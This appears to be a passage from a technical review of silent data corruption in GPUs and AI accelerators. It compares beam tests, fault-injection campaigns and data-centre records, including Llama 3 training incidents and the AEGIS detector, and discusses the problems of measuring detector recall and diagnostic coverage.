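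For comparison, the team injected faults into the same programs with a modified NVBitFI. A single bit flip in an instruction's result always corrupted only one element. When the tool instead corrupted one result in each of the 32 threads that run together, 69% to 99% of the resulting errors were blocks, depending on the number format and the GPU's arithmetic units.

The team then injected 2,000 faults of each of four kinds into YOLOv3: bit flips, single random values, random values across all 32 threads, and zeros across all 32 threads. In 32-bit floating point, the four kinds together caused critical errors 8.66 times as often as bit flips alone. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that the combined percentage of critical errors was very close to the 27% measured in the beam.

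This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The combined figure uses equal numbers of each kind of fault, but the beam test doesn't show how common each kind is in reality. Other proportions could have given anything from about 3% to 50%. The injections also used only images that had already led to critical errors during the beam test. The beam percentage is a share of the observed SDCs, while the injection percentages appear to be shares of all injected faults, including masked ones.

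The blocks are better evidence against the single-bit model. Changing the proportions can't make a fault that always corrupts one element produce a block.

### Measuring recall in a beam

Error-correcting codes and watchdogs were the only protection running in this campaign. Experimenters can run another detector during the exposure and count the wrong outputs it flags, as Hari and colleagues did with their convolution checksums, but collecting enough harmful errors takes a long time.

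Suppose a network runs ten times a second in a beam for 24 hours, and one run in 10,000 ends in silent data corruption (SDC). That gives about 86 SDCs, of which about 18 are critical if the share is 21%, as for YOLOv3 in 16-bit floating point. A detector that flags all 18 has a recall above about 85%, at 95% confidence. To show a recall above 99% at the same confidence, it would have to flag 299 critical errors without a miss, which would take about 17 days in the beam.

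A beam test also doesn't show which circuit the particle struck, so it gives designers little information about why a detector missed an error. Comparing error rates across different programs can narrow down the location. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes proton-beam tests of a Google TPU (an AI accelerator) running programs that mainly use the memory, programs that mainly use the arithmetic units, and a complete transformer. A high error rate in the memory programs would suggest faults in the memory, but wouldn't identify the particular circuit.

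A beam test measures soft errors, so it provides little evidence about permanent or intermittent defects.

### Defective chips in data centres

Evidence about defects comes mainly from companies that run very large numbers of chips. In 2021, Google and Meta each published an account of processors that silently computed wrong results. In one case Meta describes, a single wrong computation made rows disappear from the output of a data-processing program.

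The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, published a white paper on silent data corruption (SDC) in AI systems in 2025. Experts from NVIDIA, Google, Meta and Microsoft helped write it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*. An SDC leaves no entry in the hardware's logs, so operators can count only those they discover another way.

Most of the published counts come from training language models, which involves the same forward computation as inference plus steps that inference doesn't need. Krishnamoorthy and Zorian (2025) report in *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* that Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed six of them, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption (SDC).

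*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a share of 5.5%, or 37 interruptions, for a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. The category also includes other numerical problems, so the figure doesn't show that SDC has become more common. To find faulty machines, the engineers repeated identical training steps on single machines and compared the results.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a detector that runs during training. A fast first stage looks for signs of corruption, and a second stage verifies them. The paper reports 18 incidents of silent data corruption and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, with an overhead of 0.86%. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 3.5 million in the Llama 3 run. AEGIS may have detected more of the errors, or the GPUs it monitored may have had more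 defects.

SDC also occurs on chips not made by NVIDIA. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes Meta's use of AMD's MI350X, lists SDC among the new failure modes that appeared at scale but gives no rate.

A chip with a known defect fails far more often than these averages suggest. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes checks that engineers added to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. The median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days.

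### Language models on machines known to be faulty

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues from Harvard and Amazon (2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption (SDC). They trained the same language model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one at the same time. The software ran all operations in a fixed order, so healthy machines agreed bit for bit and any difference came from SDC. After each attention or feed-forward module, the researchers compared the results and overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy machine's, so that errors couldn't build up.

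The table covers the forward computation on some of the machines. It gives the highest average relative error that any module reached at one step. The relative error is the size of the error divided by the correct value.

| Machine | Wrong values per million: attention / feed-forward | Relative error: attention / feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900 / 2,250 | 318 / 976 |
| 10 | 4,780 / 1,030 | 1,120 / 262 |
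| 9 | 11 / 0.5 | 119 / 200 |
| 6 | 0.0017 / 0.00002 | 1.01 / 1 |
| 14 | 0.00006 / 0 | 1.12 / 0 |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Machines 2, 3 and 12 made no errors in this experiment either, so six of the 15 faulty machines computed every forward result correctly. On machine 10, by contrast, an average of about 80,000 of the roughly 17 million values in an attention module's output on one accelerator were wrong. An injection campaign that corrupts one activation per inference doesn't represent a machine like this.

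These figures don't show whether a range check would catch the errors. If a value that should be 0.001 becomes 1.121, its relative error is 1,120, but it may still be well within the normal range.

The errors came in bursts, and the measurement affected them. Machine 14 made errors very rarely when the researchers compared every module, but its gradients were wrong at every training step when they compared only once per step. Ma and colleagues suspect that frequent comparisons leave the accelerators less busy, making these defects less likely to cause errors. A detector that slows the chip could therefore change the fault rate it is supposed to measure.

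This also complicates their checksum test, in which the checksums flagged almost nothing on any machine except machine 14. The paper doesn't report how many errors occurred while the checksums were running, so the result can't be read as a recall of 1 in 15. The checksums may have missed errors that were too small for the threshold or that occurred outside the matrix products. Errors may also have occurred less often because the checksums slowed the machines. Ma and colleagues suggest repeating part of the computation on other hardware instead.

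*TrainSDC* notes that experimenters also can't control where or when a fault occurs on a faulty machine. All 15 machines in the study had failed the provider's tests, so the study couldn't include machines with defects that those tests miss.

### Errors missing from the record

Suppose 100 corruptions occur in a data centre. A detector catches 60 of them, and engineers trace another 10 after a training run goes wrong. Nobody notices the remaining 30. The record contains 70 incidents, so the detector seems to have a recall of 60/70, or 86%, but its true recall is 60%. If the engineers could find corruptions only through the detector, its recall would appear to be 100% however many it missed.

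The 18 incidents that AEGIS found have the same limitation. Its second stage can confirm that an alarm was genuine, which is evidence of precision. But it presumably checks only what the first stage flags, so an error that the first stage misses is never counted.

An operator could look for missed errors by repeating a random sample of the work on other hardware. With errors this rare, the sample would have to be large. If each of the 18 incidents had been a single brief error, repeating 1% of the work would have caught 0.18 of them on average. Defects that cause repeated errors would be easier to find.

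### Failure rates and fault models

Data-centre records can still supply some of the failure rates needed to calculate diagnostic coverage. If one accelerator in a thousand is defective, as Meta's estimate suggests, and each defective one produces 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, the average over all accelerators is about 900 FIT. Suppose soft errors add 10 FIT, and a detector catches 99% of the soft errors but only 40% of the errors from defects. If all these errors were equally harmful, its coverage would be

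(10 × 0.99 + 900 × 0.40) / (10 + 900) ≈ 41%.

An injection campaign limited to soft errors would give a figure of 99%. The 900 FIT figure is a rough estimate, because it combines figures from two sources and uses a median where the calculation needs a mean. Many wrong outputs may also do no harm.

Field data can also contradict a fault model, but only for similar hardware. Tung and colleagues report that a study of Alibaba's CPUs found 72–98% of corruptions were single-bit flips, while their own gate-level simulation of a GPU put the share below 40%. The CPU figure is a good reason not to dismiss single-bit flips, but it doesn't justify testing a GPU detector with them alone, because one neutron can corrupt a whole block of a matrix product on a GPU. The figure also covers only the corruptions that Alibaba found, and the ones it missed may differ.
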